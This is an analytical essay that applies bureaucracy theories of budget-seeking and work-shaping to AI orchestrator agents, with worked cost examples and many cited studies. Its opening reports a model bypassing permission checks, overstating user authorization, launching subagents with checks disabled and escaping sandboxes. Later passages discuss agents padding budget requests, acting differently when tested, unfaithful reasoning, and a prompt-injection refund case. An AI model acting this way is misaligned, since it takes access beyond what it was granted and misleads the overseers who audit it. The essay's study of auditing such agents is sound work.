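An agent can also obtain resources without asking. Testers look for this by placing the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off, and watching whether it escapes. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was less likely to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

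Such tests show whether a model crosses a boundary when it can. They don't measure whether it would ask for a larger budget, use more than its task required or keep resources in reserve. For example, an agent might borrow a password to finish a job on time and have no use for it afterward.

Monitoring of ordinary work gives some indication of why a model oversteps its permissions. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, used inside the company, had occasionally worked around safeguards or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, it had launched subagents with permission checks turned off. These incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. This is a small-scale example of the instrumental argument,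 since the model took access because the access helped with the task.

None of these studies tests budget maximization, surplus-seeking and bureau-shaping against one another, and there may be no published test that does. Most of them fix the grant in advance, so the agent can waste it or leave it unspent but cannot bargain for more. Those that reward a surplus also tell the agent to earn one. A sponsor would have to let an agent propose its own budget, and vary what the agent gains from the proposal, to learn whether it would seek a larger grant or a larger surplus without being told to.

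## Orchestrator agents that hand off routine work

Dunleavy expected senior officials to pass routine work to other people so they could do work they preferred. An orchestrator constantly hands off work because its designers built it to. We would need some reason to think that the orchestrator's own preferences, rather than its sponsor's interests, determine what it hands off before calling this bureau-shaping.

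### How an orchestrator divides a task

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a post from June 2025, describes one such system. When a user asks a question, a lead agent plans how to answer it. The agent saves the plan to a separate memory, because the plan might otherwise be lost if a long job exceeds the agent's 200,000-token context window. It then creates subagents and gives each one a brief. According to Willison (2025), who quotes the post, a brief needs an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task.

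Each subagent works in its own context window. It searches, judges what it finds and returns a summary. The lead agent combines these summaries and decides whether to send out more subagents. Once it has enough information, another agent matches the claims in the report to their sources before the user receives it.

*AOrchestra* (2026) reduces the orchestrator's choices to three. At each step it can act itself, delegate a subtask or finish. Its aim is to maximize the expected value of

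success − λ × cost,

where success is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and λ sets how much the designers care about cost. Suppose an agent working alone would succeed 60% of the time and spend $1, while a team would succeed 75% of the time and spend $4. If λ is 0.04, the team scores 0.59 and the single agent 0.56, so the orchestrator should delegate. If λ is 0.06, the team scores 0.51 and the single agent 0.54, so it should do the work itself.

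### What a team of agents costs

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team succeeded by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

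The team also used far more tokens. Agents typically used about 4 times as many as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. AI Tech Publishing's *When and How to Use Multi‑Agent LLM Systems*, a summary of Anthropic's later advice, gives a range of 3 to 10 times. Some of the early use was wasteful, as when lead agents created 50 subagents for simple queries and subagents distracted one another with constant updates.

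Much of the gain may have come from the extra tokens rather than the division of labor. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. A fair comparison has to give the single agent as much compute as the team.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to do this. They gave single agents and four kinds of team the same tools, prompts and computational budgets in 260 configurations. The table shows how teams with an orchestrator performed on four of the six sets of tasks.

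| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with an orchestrator and subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Common office work | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

The web research result is striking because Anthropic's system does the same kind of work. The two results do not contradict each other, since the models and questions differed, but the near-zero gain at equal compute suggests that extra tokens explain a good part of Anthropic's 90% gain.

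The Minecraft tasks show how delegation can create unnecessary work. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. The agents then used tokens telling one another about it. Across the tasks, coordination added between 58% and 515% to the single agent's resource use, and 285% in teams with an orchestrator.

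Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could succeed more than 45% of the time, though the regression behind this threshold explained only 37% of the variation in performance. The newest models they tested were from 2025. If the threshold has stayed near 45%, better models have made teams less useful for many tasks.

Later studies also found that the shape of the task matters. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that take several linked steps. Given the same number of reasoning tokens, single agents did as well or better. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) represent a job as a network of steps, with links between those that depend on each other. A bridge is a link whose removal would split the network in two. Subagents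 tend to help when a job has separable parts joined by a few bridges, such as researching three companies and then comparing them. A single agent often does better when most steps depend on many others. Adding more agents, or letting subagents create their own subagents, did not reliably help.

Good delegation also requires a capable orchestrator. *The Harness Effect* (2026) scored how reliably different models delegated. The two strongest models got 0.86 and 0.85, while fast, cheap models got between 0.42 and 0.45. A sponsor who puts a cheap model in charge to save money may therefore pay for many failed hand-offs.

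### Division of labor or hiving-off?

An AI-run unit might handle customer complaints for a software company. Its orchestrator has subagents sort the complaints and answer the simple ones. The orchestrator writes their briefs, can take the work back at any time, and remains accountable to the company for the result. This is ordinary division of labor, like a manager giving letters to a clerk.

Hiving-off would move the responsibility and the money out of the unit along with the work. The company might set up a second unit for simple complaints, give it its own compute allotment, and hold it responsible for handling them. Contracting out can have a similar effect if an outside firm takes over responsibility for the work, although the money still passes through the first unit's budget. The orchestrators in the experiments above could do neither. They could choose who did a piece of work, but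 they remained responsible for getting it done.

Dunleavy's four budgets need some adapting before they fit the complaints unit. The amounts below are invented, in thousands of dollars a month.

| Budget | What it covers in an AI-run unit | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Compute for the orchestrator and its own subagents | 40 |
| Bureau | The core budget plus paid outside services, such as translation | 70 |
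| Program | The bureau budget plus allotments passed to other units, such as one that fixes the reported bugs | 100 |
| Super-program | The program budget plus other units' own allotments whose use it directs | 120 |

Dunleavy sorted spending by who receives it. This doesn't work for an AI-run unit, because nearly all the money for its own reasoning goes to an outside company that sells tokens. Sorting by who directs the work is more useful. If the orchestrator writes the brief and checks the answer, the tokens belong in the core budget, whichever company's model produces them. If the orchestrator buys a finished service and lets the supplier decide how to provide it, the payment belongs outside the core budget.

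Suppose 25 of the unit's core budget pays for handling routine complaints and 15 pays for studying what customers want and advising the company's managers. The routine work also accounts for 25 of the 30 for outside services and all of the 30 passed to other units.

| Arrangement | Core | Outside services | Passed on | Total | Core share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit's own subagents do the routine work | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 40% |
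| A contractor does it, paid from the unit's budget | 15 | 55 | 30 | 100 | 15% |
| A separate unit takes it over, with its own grant | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 75% |
| The same, and the company grants 10 more for advice | 25 | 5 | 0 | 30 | 83% |

The orchestrator spends its time on advice in all four rows, so the core share is no better a guide here than it was for the hypothetical ministry. In the last row the company pays 110 in total because the separate unit now spends 80.

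### Other reasons to delegate

*AOrchestra*'s formula has no term for the kind of work an orchestrator does. An orchestrator that follows it will hand off a tedious job only if this raises the chance of success enough to justify the cost. Bureau-shaping would add a penalty for doing work the orchestrator disliked. In the earlier example with λ at 0.06, the orchestrator should work alone, because working alone scores 0.54 and delegating scores 0.51. A penalty of 0.05 for doing the tedious work itself would lower the first score to 0.49, so the orchestrator would delegate. The sponsor would then pay $3 more for an improvement it did not consider worth the money.

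We can infer such a penalty from behavior only after allowing for more ordinary explanations, starting with the designer's instructions. In instructions that Willison reproduces, Anthropic tells the lead agent of its research system to leave extensive tool use to the subagents. An observer who saw only the result might conclude that the lead agent disliked searching. For its coding tool, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises users to direct Claude toward subagents when a task involves ten or more files, or three or more independent pieces of work.

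*Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System* (2025) shows how much control designers can have over delegation. A small model could solve problems itself or consult OpenAI's stronger o3. Its prompts and training led it to work alone in a low-budget mode and to consult o3 in a high-budget mode. The small model was seeking help with problems that o3 could solve better, which is nearly the opposite of an official giving boring work to a clerk.

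Some delegation goes beyond what users want. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.6 has "a strong predilection for subagents" and may send one to explore code when a direct search would be faster. Claude Opus 5 also delegates more readily than earlier models. Exploring code is fairly routine, so this behavior could reflect either bureau-shaping or a habit of delegating everything. Anthropic suggests instructing the model to work directly on simple tasks and on those that need continuous context. *MS-Eval* (2026) offers a way to measure such habits, with separate rates for unnecessary delegation and missed opportunities to delegate. A high rate of unnecessary delegation would be evidence of slack, but it would be evidence of bureau-shaping only if the rate were also higher for work the model avoids when it has a choice.

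Cost is another ordinary reason to delegate. Anthropic's research team used the more expensive Opus model to plan and the cheaper Sonnet model to search. If a company pays $5 for a step on one model and $1 on another, and the results are equally good, it will want the cheaper model to do the step, whatever the orchestrator prefers. If cost is the reason, delegation should fall when the subagents run on the same model as the orchestrator, unless delegating saves time or protects the orchestrator's context.

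Limited context probably explains more of this delegation than a preference for interesting work does. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) argues that a subagent is valuable mainly for what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context, where every token competes for attention. Garg built the argument from a single incident and calls it exploratory. OCDevel gives an example from Anthropic's guidance in which a subagent read about 6,100 tokens of files and returned 420, which took up 93% less of the orchestrator's context. This explanation predicts that an orchestrator will hand off work that requires a lot of reading but only a short answer, even if the reading is fascinating, and will keep a dull job that takes only a few lines.

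Models may delegate very little when designers leave the choice to them. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 11 models call on one another during three sets of tasks. Given only the others' names, the models made an average of 0.41 hand-offs per task on general research questions, 0.17 on tasks that required calling software functions, and 0.02 in customer-service conversations. A strong general dislike of doing the work themselves should have produced more hand-offs. However, Gao and colleagues did not sort the tasks by how tedious they were, and the customer-service agents had to follow a policy that may have kept them from delegating.

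Some models did favor certain partners. GPT-5.5 chose models from its own developer 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, although this figure is based on only 52 hand-offs. Anthropic's models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Google's other models less often than chance. A sponsor would want to know about this favoritism, just as it would want to know about an official who kept hiring his old firm. But favoritism in choosing who gets the work is a separate issue from bureau-shaping, which concerns the work an official keeps.

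### Do models prefer some tasks to others?

There is now good evidence that models choose some kinds of task over others. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other, and then do the one they picked. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors.

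At the same output length, the models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. Wanting to save tokens would not explain this, since that motive would apply equally to metaphors. The gap was wider for more capable models. The correlation between capability and the gap was 0.83 among nine models that always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among nine that did not reason, which is too uncertain to be strong evidence on its own.

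A tendency to avoid mistakes could explain part of the pattern. A list of 160 temperatures has 160 chances of error, whereas nobody can mark a metaphor wrong in the same way. A model that learned in training to avoid wrong answers might choose the shorter list even if it had no aversion to tedium. But the most capable models avoided the long lists most, and they should make the fewest mistakes with temperatures, so error avoidance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

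When Wang and colleagues had the models choose between pieces of professional work, the models tended to prefer scientific and technical jobs to real estate and retail. The researchers cut off each answer after 300 tokens, but the models did not know this in advance. *Task Preferences*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with 3,600 invented tasks. Of the models tested, Mythos Preview had the strongest preference for difficult tasks, and it was the first with a statistically significant preference for complex work that it could explore on its own. In Dunleavy's theory, senior officials also prefer innovative work and freedom in how they do it.

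These choices have some basis inside the models. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a pattern of internal activity, called a preference vector, that predicts which task a model will pick and can be used to change that choice. The pattern normally scores harmful tasks below harmless ones, but the order flips when the model plays an evil character. So a model told to lead a team might have different preferences from one told to help a user.

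These experiments do not test delegation. Wang and colleagues' models could choose the shorter list but could not give the longer one to a subagent. Nobody needed the longer list, so the models gave up nothing by avoiding it. An orchestrator whose score depends on finishing the job has a reason to do dull work that those models lacked. Wang and colleagues cite Zhou and Ackerman's attempt to get better work out of models by appealing to their preferences, which had no reliable effect. *Social Priors* (2026) calls tedium the largest known preference in this literature, and its experiment lets models opt out of a task. Opting out is closer to bureau-shaping, but it leaves the task undone, whereas an official who hives off a benefits office expects somebody else to run it.

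### What gets lost in the hand-off

A subagent has only the information in its brief and whatever its own searches find. In *DecisionBench*, a model that received a subtask had no access to the earlier conversation. LangChain quotes Anthropic on what happened when lead agents wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

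Information also gets lost on the way back. Suppose a customer's contract contains 40 terms and the subagent reports the 5 that seem relevant. If the answer depends on a sixth, the orchestrator cannot recover it from the summary and has to go back to the contract. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* makes this point in general using the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory which states that processing a message cannot add information about the thing it describes. The officials at New Zealand's Department of Labour who wanted to keep the Employment Service feared a similar loss. An orchestrator is better placed than they were if it can still open the original files, but it may lose that access once a separate unit owns them.

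An orchestrator that checks its subagents' work can limit the damage. Kim and colleagues' index of the estimated extra work caused by coordination failures was 17.2 for teams that simply joined the agents' answers together and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. By their other measure, the share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's, so an index of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many mistakes.

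Suppose the complaints unit wrongly refuses a refund because a subagent overlooked an exception in the contract. The subagent made the error, but the orchestrator accepted its answer without checking and may not have mentioned exceptions in its brief. The company can trace the error if it kept the messages, but for most purposes it doesn't need to, because the unit is responsible either way and has to correct the mistake.

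After hiving-off, the messages would still show who did what, but they might not show who was responsible for checking. The second unit could blame the rules it inherited, and the first could say that refunds are no longer its job. Britain's home secretary and the head of the Prison Service had much the same dispute in 1995.

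## How to tell the three kinds of AI unit apart

If an AI-run unit costs more than expected, the company may be buying too much work or paying too much for it, or the unit may be handing off work the company wanted it to do. The company can start by checking its records, because the three theories predict different patterns in them. A reshaper is a unit that behaves as the bureau-shaping theory predicts. A unit can look like a budget maximizer, a surplus-seeker or a reshaper even if its agent has no preferences, because a scoring rule or a habit from training can produce the same pattern.

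### Signs and records

| Sign | Budget maximizer | Surplus-seeker | Reshaper | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | As large as the sponsor will grant | Smaller, because it turns down growth that would reduce its surplus | Falls when routine work leaves | Allotment requests, billing |
| Output | Too much | About right, or too little | Less routine work, more of the work it prefers | Task logs |
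| Price per unit of output | Close to minimum cost | Well above minimum cost | No clear prediction | Billing and task logs |
| Unused or unexplained resources | Few | Many | No clear prediction | Billing and task logs |
| Core share | No clear prediction | Rises if it takes the surplus as extra compute for itself | Changes sharply, in either direction | Billing, allotments to other units |
| Work handed elsewhere | Little | Only work that carries no surplus | Routine work, along with its budget | Transfers of responsibility |

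Billing records show how many tokens the unit used, but an inflated bill could be the fault of the model's supplier. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) points out that a supplier paid by the token earns more if it reports a longer output. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) adds that a supplier could secretly instruct the model to think in as many steps as possible. This doesn't mean that suppliers cheat, but a company should rule out overcharging before it blames the agent. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed an audit in which an outsider queries the supplier repeatedly. In their experiments, it caught a dishonest supplier within about 70 outputs, with less than a 5% chance of accusing an honest one. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) uses signed receipts to tie each charge to a real call. Both methods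 can verify a bill, but neither shows whether the work needed those tokens.

The company needs task logs for that. According to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, a full log includes the agent's instructions, every step it took, the finished work and how the grader judged it. A count of finished tasks can mislead. The paper cites a finding that software project maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed a well-known coding test. Some companies also struggle to measure their output. Uber's president, quoted in the Financial Times' *‘We created a monster’*, said it was very hard to connect the company's AI usage figures with more useful features for customers.

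The company can compare a unit's allotment requests with what it used. The requests are most informative if the company also asks for estimates when no money depends on them. Lin and colleagues found that agents usually guess too low in that case. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same when eight models estimated the cost of software repairs before starting them. An agent whose estimates become much too high once its grant depends on them is probably padding its requests.

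Records of transfers of responsibility are the easiest to overlook. The disputed refund in the complaints unit showed that the company needs to know who must check the work as well as who did it.

### A larger grant

Suppose a company funds an AI-run unit that has the same costs as the bridge bureau, and values the unit's tasks as the bureau's sponsor values repairs. Amounts are in thousands of dollars. A budget maximizer does 40 tasks for 2,400, and a surplus-seeker does 20 for 1,600. The company then becomes willing to pay 450 more for any program.

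The budget maximizer now does 45 tasks, which cost its entire budget of 2,925. The surplus-seeker still does 20, and its surplus grows from 800 to 1,250, much as Wyckoff's slack-maximizing department kept all of its extra money. A reshaper would spend the extra money on the work it prefers, so the company needs to check which kinds of task increased.

Output can also stay the same because the agent doesn't know how to use a larger grant, which may be true of agents that tend to stop early. By contrast, when *Agent in a Bottle* let agents exceed their budgets, Claude Opus 5's score on one task rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A surplus-seeker's output would stay the same too, but it would also keep the money or spend it on something else, which would show up in the bills.

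The message announcing the grant could itself change how a unit behaves, so the company must also control for that. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, gave coding agents a strict token limit for fixing faulty programs. The agents fixed 53.5% when the instructions didn't mention the limit, 57.9% when they did, and 60.7% when they instead included an irrelevant sentence of the same length, which said that the task was one of a batch. The improvement may therefore not have come from knowing the budget. A company that tells one unit about a larger grant should send a similar unit an equally long message about something else.

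### A fall in cost

Now suppose the tasks become cheaper. In the standing example, *c*, roughly the cost of the first task, falls from 20 to 10.

| Unit | *c* | Tasks | Budget | Price per task | True cost per task | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget maximizer | 20 | 40 | 2,400 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Budget maximizer | 10 | 45 | 2,475 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Surplus-seeker | 20 | 20 | 1,600 | 80 | 40 | 800 |
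| Surplus-seeker | 10 | 22.5 | 1,744 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 1,013 |

The budget maximizer's true cost and price per task both fall by 5, so it passes on the whole saving. The surplus-seeker's true cost falls by 7.5 but its price falls by only 2.5, so it passes on a third of the saving.

Both units do 12.5% more tasks, so the company could not tell them apart by output growth. Budget growth would mislead it, because the surplus-seeker's budget grows by 9% and the budget maximizer's by only 3%.

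In this model, the surplus-seeker passes on *b*/(2*b* + *d*) of the fall in its true cost. If *b* and *d* are both 1, the share is a third. If every task costs the same, *d* is zero and the share is a half, which may be more realistic for a unit that can buy any number of tokens at a fixed price. The share is never more than half, so a unit that passes on nearly all of the fall is not behaving like this surplus-seeker.

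A unit that passes on none of a cost saving is harder to interpret. If *d* is 0.25, a budget maximizer does 50 tasks, the most the company can use. It charges 50 per task before and after the change, while its true cost per task falls from 32.5 to 22.5. The company can recognize this case by asking what the last task was worth to it. The budget maximizer's last task is worth almost nothing, whereas a surplus-seeker stops when the last task is worth about what it costs.

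All these comparisons depend on knowing the true cost. Niskanen warned in 1968 that an analyst might learn from a bureau's budget and output only what the sponsor was willing to pay. A cut in the price of tokens gives a company more information, because it knows the size of the cut. If the price halves and the unit works the same way, its token bill per task should halve too. If the bill barely falls, the unit is using more tokens per task, and the company can check whether the work got better.

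### An offer to take over routine work

The complaints unit in the earlier example spends 100 a month, 80 of it on routine complaints. Suppose another unit offers to take over those complaints, along with the 80 and responsibility for the results.

A budget maximizer refuses, because it would lose four-fifths of its budget. A surplus-seeker refuses if the routine work could be done for 60, because it would lose a surplus of 20. If the work really costs 80, it loses no surplus by agreeing. A reshaper agrees in both cases, because it wants to be rid of the work. The offer therefore identifies a reshaper most clearly when the routine work carries a surplus, since only a reshaper would then agree.

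The money has to move with the work, because if the unit could hand over the complaints and keep the 80, a budget maximizer would lose nothing by agreeing and a surplus-seeker would gain.

An agent that wants to serve the company might also agree, if it expects the other unit to do the job better. So the company should make a matching offer for the unit's advisory work, with the same budget, the same surplus and an equally capable recipient. An agent that gives up the complaints work but argues to keep the advisory work is behaving like a reshaper. If it agrees to both offers, it may just be agreeable, as Claudius was with customers who wanted discounts.

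### A benchmark from a second supplier

For the last trial, the company pays a second supplier to do a sample of the same tasks. If the supplier does 20 tasks for 40 each, a surplus-seeker that charges 80 per task will have trouble justifying the difference.

The two suppliers should do the same number of tasks. A budget maximizer that wastes nothing and does 40 tasks at 60 each would look 50% too expensive beside a supplier that did 20 at 40 each, but the second supplier would also have to charge 60 each if it did all 40. The company's problem in this case is that it bought the last 20 tasks.

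One run of each task isn't enough either. Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt 500 software repairs four times each. On average, a model's most expensive run on a problem cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as much. Even so, one run is more useful than data on other tasks. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that predictions of a new task's cost from four other tasks had a median error of 161%, and that one cheap run of the new task gave a much better starting point.

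Differences between models complicate the comparison further. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the models that used more tokens overall also used more on the problems that every model solved. Mester's criticism of the bank studies applies here, because two units with different technologies can have different costs even if neither pursues a surplus. The company could run one benchmark with the unit's own model to help find waste in how the unit works, and another with a different model to see whether it could buy the work more cheaply elsewhere.

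The unit's reaction to the benchmark is also evidence. A surplus-seeker can lower its price immediately without changing how it works, because it never needed the extra money. A unit that is merely inefficient has to find a better method first, or its work will get worse.

### How each sign can mislead

Reserves are the easiest sign to misread, because an agent with idle memory may need it a moment later. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured two coding agents that averaged only 13.2% and 7.6% of a single processor core, but their memory use could change by as much as 2.9 gigabytes within a second, mostly when they ran other software. *TenonAgent* (2026) notes that the usual systems give an agent a fixed allotment for the whole job, however much its needs fluctuate.

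The company can compare the reserve with past variation in the unit's costs. If monthly costs average 800 with a standard deviation of 100, and follow a bell curve, a reserve of about 165 would be enough in 19 months out of 20. A unit that holds 800 in reserve would need a reason beyond normal variation in its costs. The company could also release money in stages, because uncertainty shrinks as the work proceeds. *TokenCast* (2026), for example, updates its estimate after each call of how many tokens are still needed.

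Large requests can come from the way agents share resources. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes five agents sharing one server. Each does better by asking for more compute, until their combined demand slows them all down. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), agents asked for too much at the same time, apparently because they saw the same false patterns in a few rounds of history. A company could give each agent its own allotment and see whether the excessive requests stop.

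A high price may also reflect harder tasks, and human ratings of difficulty only partly correct for this. In Bai and colleagues' data, 6.7% of the repairs that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair expected to take over an hour. This is another reason to benchmark on the same tasks rather than on tasks that look equally hard. An expensive model can also be worth its price. On difficult mathematics questions, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models which reason at length were better value once a wrong answer cost more than $0.20.

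People, rather than the agents, sometimes cause the pattern. Amazon ranked its staff by how much AI they used, then dropped the ranking after people gamed it and drove up costs, according to The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’*. Anyone who saw only the bills might have blamed the agents. In *TokenBudgeting*, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) attribute the widely reported overspending at companies such as Meta and Uber to poor incentives that they did not find at other organizations. Similarly, a transfer of routine work may look like bureau-shaping by the agent when a manager ordered it. The company should find out who proposed the transfer and whether the agent had any alternative.

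Finally, an agent may behave differently if it suspects a test. A surplus-seeker that recognized the second supplier's benchmark as an audit might cut its spending until the audit ended. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) presents a model that behaves differently in tests and was trained not to mention this in its reasoning. Because the researchers built the model to behave this way, it shows only that a company can't rely on an agent to reveal its suspicions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes tasks from real work and runs them in a test environment. If the agent becomes suspicious only there, the cause is the environment. For budgets, a company can often avoid artificial tests, because real grants grow, token prices fall and managers reorganize units anyway.

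### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

Political scientists who studied Next Steps disagreed about whether to trust officials' accounts of their motives. An AI agent's account of why it wanted the money is at least as doubtful, though asking for it would be much easier.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which researchers gave models hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. A similar problem turned up in newer models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed individual steps from models' written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps proved necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which had learned to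 reason through trial and error, 74% to 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six kinds of task. Some models' reasoning is therefore better evidence of how they reached their answers than others', and a company would have to test its own model.

An explanation can be convincing but inaccurate. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models were better at identifying what their answers depended on, but one style of prompt made the explanations more like a human's and less faithful to how the model had decided.

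Explanations still have some value. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that people who read a model's explanations were better at predicting its answers to related questions. A company can therefore draw a prediction from an agent's explanation and test it. If the complaints unit says it keeps a reserve for busy Mondays, the company can send some of Monday's complaints elsewhere and see whether the unit asks for less.

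### What logs and reruns add

A company with an AI-run unit can keep every message its agents exchange, and can often return to the moment before a decision and let the agent decide again. This lets it run the unit with and without a change and compare the results. Dowding and James wanted to make that comparison for Britain's Next Steps reform, but nobody could observe what would have happened without the reform. Its historians had only a few declassified files and the memories of retired officials.

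Reruns also give minimum cost a practical meaning. Liu and Li (2026) survey this research in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*. They account separately for what each step in a task log cost and what it contributed. They call a run wasteful if the agent could feasibly have achieved the same result for less under the same conditions. To measure a step's contribution, they replace it with a neutral one and see how much worse the result becomes.

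A search for waste can start with the logs. Bai and colleagues found that agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files in their most expensive runs. Rereading a file may be useful, so the next step is to remove some of the repetition and run the task again. This test needs more caution with a safety check, because removing the check makes no difference in runs where nothing would have gone wrong. Liu and Li count risk separately for a similar reason, since deleting the wrong data takes very few tokens.

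Reruns can also separate inability from poor budgeting. *R³-Bench* gave models each problem both on its own and in a set with a shared token budget. When the budget was very tight, the most common reason models failed problems they could solve separately was that they had spent the tokens on others. With a looser budget, the most common reason was that they stopped after partial progress. A sponsor who saw only the failures might have paid for a more capable model, even though these units did not lack capability.

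In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) reruns an agent many times from each step to find which decision caused a bad outcome. In his example, a customer-support agent receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, sends the money and writes a confirmation. The payment is only the result of the decision to refund. Shah identifies the cause as the last step at which deciding again could still prevent the refund. Asking another model to read the log is a poor substitute, since the best such judges found the right step only about 14% of the time on a standard test.

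The same method could test for bureau-shaping. The company would return to the moment before a hand-off and change the kind of work, but not its cost or chance of success. Suppose in 100 reruns the orchestrator hands off the job 70 times when it involves alphabetizing names, but only 30 times when it involves writing advice. That difference would be much better evidence of a preference than anything we have about permanent secretaries.

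Shah notes that a model running on a supplier's shared computers can give different answers to the same input, even on its most predictable setting. The company therefore has to pay for many reruns and compare how often something happens across them. Shah's method also doesn't cover tools with real effects. A company can replay a refund decision with a simulated payment system, but it can't replay a month of dealings with real customers.

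### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

A company with a budget-maximizing unit needs to limit the unit's volume, which in the standing example would mean 20 tasks instead of 40. It also needs to limit the price, because the unit can still ask for 1,600, the full value of the 20 tasks, and half of that would be slack. The company should at least refuse to pay more than the 60 per task it paid before, which would reduce the bill to 1,200. With a benchmark of 40 per task, it could reduce the bill to 800.

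Many companies limit tokens instead of tasks. Uber, for example, restricts employees to $1,500 a month for each AI tool. Such limits can reduce how much work gets done. In an experiment by Nabi and colleagues, agents without a token limit fixed 73.5% of the programs and used about 10,100 tokens per attempt. With the limit, they fixed 53.5% and used about 630. The average number of tokens per fix fell from 13,720 to 1,179, but the limit also prevented 20 fixes in every 100 attempts, and each of these would have taken about 47,000 tokens. A company should impose such a limit only if a fix is worth less to it than those 47,000 tokens. The programs were small and the models were open, so the numbers will differ elsewhere, but any company can do the same calculation. When the researchers told agents about a limit but didn't enforce it, token use fell by only 8%.

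A volume limit does not restrain a surplus-seeker that already does the right number of tasks. This unit needs cost benchmarks and a rival that could take its work. Competition can lower prices quickly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that models that reason at length once cost 83 times as much per token as ordinary ones, and that within two quarters R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had helped push the ratio down to about a half. But that competition was between model suppliers, and a unit can still use too many cheap tokens. To press the unit itself, the company could regularly send some of its tasks to another unit and move more work to whichever does it well for less. The rival should run on a different model, because two units on the same model may be wasteful in the same ways. Someone also has to check the quality of the work, since a unit can easily beat a cost benchmark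 by doing the work badly.

A reshaper should remain answerable for its routine work until the company approves a transfer and the new unit accepts in writing both the work and the job of checking the results. The company should also add the two units' budgets together before it counts the transfer as a saving. Even if the transfer saves nothing, the company may leave the work with the new unit if that unit handles complaints better.
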